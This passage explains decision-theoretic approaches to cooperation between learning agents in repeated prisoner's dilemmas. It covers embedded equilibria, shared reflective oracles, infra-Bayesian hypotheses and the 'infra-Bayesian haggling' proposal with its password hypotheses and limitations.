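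An embedded equilibrium is stricter, because beliefs about untaken actions must come from a distribution that describes how the players are actually related. Suppose a developer always gives Alice and Bob the same program. The distribution then pairs any defection by Alice with a defection by Bob. She gets 3 by cooperating and would get 1 by defecting, so mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium even in a single round. If their programs were unrelated, then under the distribution, Bob would cooperate whatever she did. She would get 5 by defecting, so mutual cooperation would not be an equilibrium.

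Meulemans and colleagues present their approach as an alternative to logical counterfactuals. Alice is uncertain which program she is running, so she can consider each action without imagining her program giving an output that it cannot give. Once she is sure she will cooperate, however, her beliefs about what would happen if she defected have to come from somewhere else, and the definition of an embedded equilibrium takes the required distribution as given. When a developer copies a program, there is an obvious distribution to use, but two agents from different developers could disagree about which one is right.

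The subjective version also excludes very little when players do not know their own payoffs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies is then a subjective embedded equilibrium under some beliefs. For example, an agent might never depart from her routine because she would take any departure as evidence that she lives in a universe where things go badly.

In that setting, an ordinary Bayesian agent can also learn to cooperate if her hypotheses include a world in which her move causes Bob to make the same one. Meulemans and colleagues show that she starts cooperating under the same conditions as the embedded agent, although her belief that she causes Bob's move is false. They defend the embedded agent's prior by arguing that a universe with two identical agents is simple, while a world in which her move causes Bob's seems contrived.

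### Different priors and different oracles

Players with different priors still approach a subjective embedded equilibrium if each prior contains a grain of truth and gives some probability to every possible history. But Meulemans and colleagues prove convergence to an embedded equilibrium only for players who all have the same beliefs.

Changing Bob's prior in the earlier example shows how cooperation can fail. Suppose he starts with a 6 percent credence that Alice is a copy, while she still starts with 20 percent. If Bob played against a real copy of himself, both would start cooperating in the seventh round. Against Alice, he defects in the first two rounds, as she does. In the third round, she cooperates but he defects, because his credence has risen only to 16 percent. Both now know that they are not copies. Their beliefs are accurate, and they reach an equilibrium in which both defect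 in every later round. Either of them would have cooperated with a player who had the same prior.

The result is this severe because the example treats similarity as all or nothing. A prior that also covered near-copies could accommodate one mismatch. But Alice and Bob would then need similar views about how near-copies behave, and agents with different rules of thumb may not share such views.

A more basic problem arises if the two programs use different oracles. Suppose Alice's program cooperates if its oracle predicts that Bob's program is more likely than not to cooperate, and Bob's program does the same with hers. A reflective oracle could consistently predict that both cooperate, that both defect, or that each cooperates half the time, and any of these predictions would be right if both programs used that oracle. But if Alice's oracle predicts cooperation and Bob's predicts defection,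 she cooperates and gets 0, while he defects and gets 5.

The results of Leike and colleagues, Wyeth and colleagues, and Meulemans and colleagues rely on a shared oracle. Meulemans and colleagues call this a kind of "precomputed consistency" and list removing it as future work. They also propose an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about one mixture of universes. It handles programs that never finish more naturally, but agents who use it must share a prior as well as the oracle, and they can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. With a shared oracle, Alice and Bob can have different priors over opponents, but they must have the oracle in common before they meet, just as they needed a common prior in Aumann's theorem.

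Meulemans and colleagues also acknowledge that a practical version of their agent would probably lack a grain of truth. It is an open question how accurate its predictions would be without one.

### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, allows hypotheses that describe the world only partially. Filan describes it as a change to Bayesian decision theory for agents whose real environment may not be among the possibilities they can consider. It is also meant for environments that, like Omega, can simulate an agent's later choices and reward or punish her in advance.

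An ordinary hypothesis about Bob assigns a definite probability to each of his possible moves. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and Alice assumes only that the true one is in the set. The entry *infra-Bayesianism* in nLab, an online mathematics encyclopedia, traces the idea to imprecise probability theory, where such sets are called credal sets. *Fixed points in mortal population games* compares these hypotheses to physical laws, which predict only some things. Newton's laws, for example, predict the path of a falling object but not tomorrow's weather.

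Alice judges each action by its worst expected payoff over the set. Suppose she believes only that Bob will cooperate with a probability between 20 and 60 percent, whatever she does. At worst, cooperating gets her 0.6 and defecting gets her 1.8, so she defects. Now suppose she believes that if she cooperates, Bob will cooperate at least 80 percent of the time, and has no idea what he will do if she defects. Cooperating gets her at least 2.4, while defecting might get her only 1, so she cooperates. This caution could lower her payoff, because Bob might have cooperated even if she defected, but she doesn't have to invent a probability for a case she knows nothing about.

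In a repeated game, a partial hypothesis can be useful even if Alice cannot predict many of Bob's moves. Suppose he always cooperates in even-numbered rounds, while his other moves depend on digits of pi that she cannot calculate. If she knows only the first part, she can defect in every round and guarantee an average payoff of at least 3 per round, because she gets 5 in even rounds and at least 1 in odd rounds.

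Infra-Bayesian agents can learn to get at least the payoff they could guarantee themselves against any opponent. In a prisoner's dilemma, that guaranteed payoff is only 1 per round. They can achieve it by learning the rules of the game, without learning anything about each other.

### Haggling

*Infra-Bayesian haggling* develops an idea of Kosoy's about how such agents might do better. Alice starts with a finite list of hypotheses about Bob. She values each at the highest average payoff she could guarantee if it were true, and acts on the most valuable one that Bob's moves have not yet contradicted. The list always includes the hypothesis that anything may happen, which he cannot contradict, so she never runs out. She is therefore optimistic in choosing a hypothesis, but then plans for the worst case it allows.

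In a prisoner's dilemma, Alice's most valuable hypothesis is that Bob always cooperates, because she could then get 5 in every round by defecting. Bob starts with the same hypothesis about her, so both defect and both hypotheses fail. They then try hypotheses with slightly lower payoffs, and demand less after each failure. They can stop only when some pattern of play would give both of them what they demand. The table shows some of the patterns they could settle on.

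| Alice's average payoff | Bob's average payoff | Pattern of play |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | Both always cooperate |
| 2 | 3.67 | Alice always cooperates, Bob cooperates in two rounds out of three |
| 1 | 4.33 | Alice always cooperates, Bob cooperates in one round out of three |

If they lower their demands at about the same rate, they reach full or nearly full cooperation. If Alice has slightly fewer ambitious hypotheses than Bob, she lowers her demands sooner and gets less than he does. If their priors are very different, she may lower her demand to 1 while he is still demanding much more, and could then end up with the last pattern in the table. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* considers permanent defection more likely, because the hypothesis that anything may happen is simple and nothing can refute it.

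The players also need to start cooperating at the same time. The proposal relies on "password" hypotheses, in which each player believes the other will cooperate after seeing them make a particular series of moves, and will continue as long as they cooperate too. Suppose Alice plays the password defect, cooperate, defect, and Bob plays cooperate, cooperate, defect. Both start cooperating in the fourth round, as each expected the other to. Neither password affected the other player, but nothing that happens will contradict either hypothesis. If Bob's password had two more moves, both defections, he would still be defecting in the fourth round, and Alice would give up her hypothesis.

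Each player's hypotheses can misdescribe the other player and still lead the two to cooperate. Alice doesn't need a model of how Bob reasons, and they can have different priors and lists of hypotheses. She needs to know her own payoffs but not his.

### What haggling still assumes

*Infra-Bayesian haggling* includes a proof about a single learner, Alice. If Bob fits one of her hypotheses, her average payoff approaches at least the value of that hypothesis as she becomes more patient. A second result extends this to an infinite list of hypotheses, with Alice considering more of them as her patience grows. Neither result guarantees cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, because if the only true hypothesis on her list is that anything may happen, she can be sure of a payoff of only 1.

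The claims about two learners are conjectures. One is that play will settle into a repeating cycle that either is close to Pareto-optimal or gives one player only what she could have guaranteed herself while the other plays a best response. Another is that in games with a single Pareto-optimal outcome, such as the stag hunt, players will find that outcome if they give enough weight to passwords of sufficiently varied lengths. In a review published with the proposal, Kosoy calls the argument informal and does not consider even the conjecture rigorous yet.

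The proposal also assumes that Bob haggles the same way Alice does, has enough password hypotheses of his own, and lowers his demands at a rate not too different from hers. The hypotheses cannot involve probabilities, so if Bob defects at random in 1 percent of rounds, the only hypothesis that fits his behavior is that anything may happen.

The proofs also assume that Alice can always undo the effects of her earlier moves, because she needs to test one hypothesis without ruining her prospects under the others. This assumption fails if Bob never forgives a defection. Alice's first hypothesis tells her to defect, and after that she can never average more than 1. A cautious Bayesian who considered an unforgiving Bob likely enough would have cooperated from the start and got 3 in every round.

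With three players, haggling can stop at a result that is worse for everyone than another they could have reached. In one example, Alice, Bob and Charlie each demand 1, 2 or 3. They get what they ask for if their demands are 3, 3 and 1, or 1, 1 and 3. If Alice and Bob both demand 2, they get it and Charlie gets nothing. Any other demands leave all three with nothing. If they all start at 3 and lower their demands together, Alice and Bob stop at 2, although all three would have been better off with 3, 3 and 1.

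Even with two players, a developer could try to exploit the procedure by giving an agent many ambitious hypotheses, so that it lowers its demands slowly. If only one developer did this, its agent would tend to get the better settlement, unless the other agent gave up first and defected. If both did it, their agents would spend longer defecting before settling. The agents no longer need accurate beliefs about each other, but their priors still determine whether they gain from cooperation and how they share the gains.
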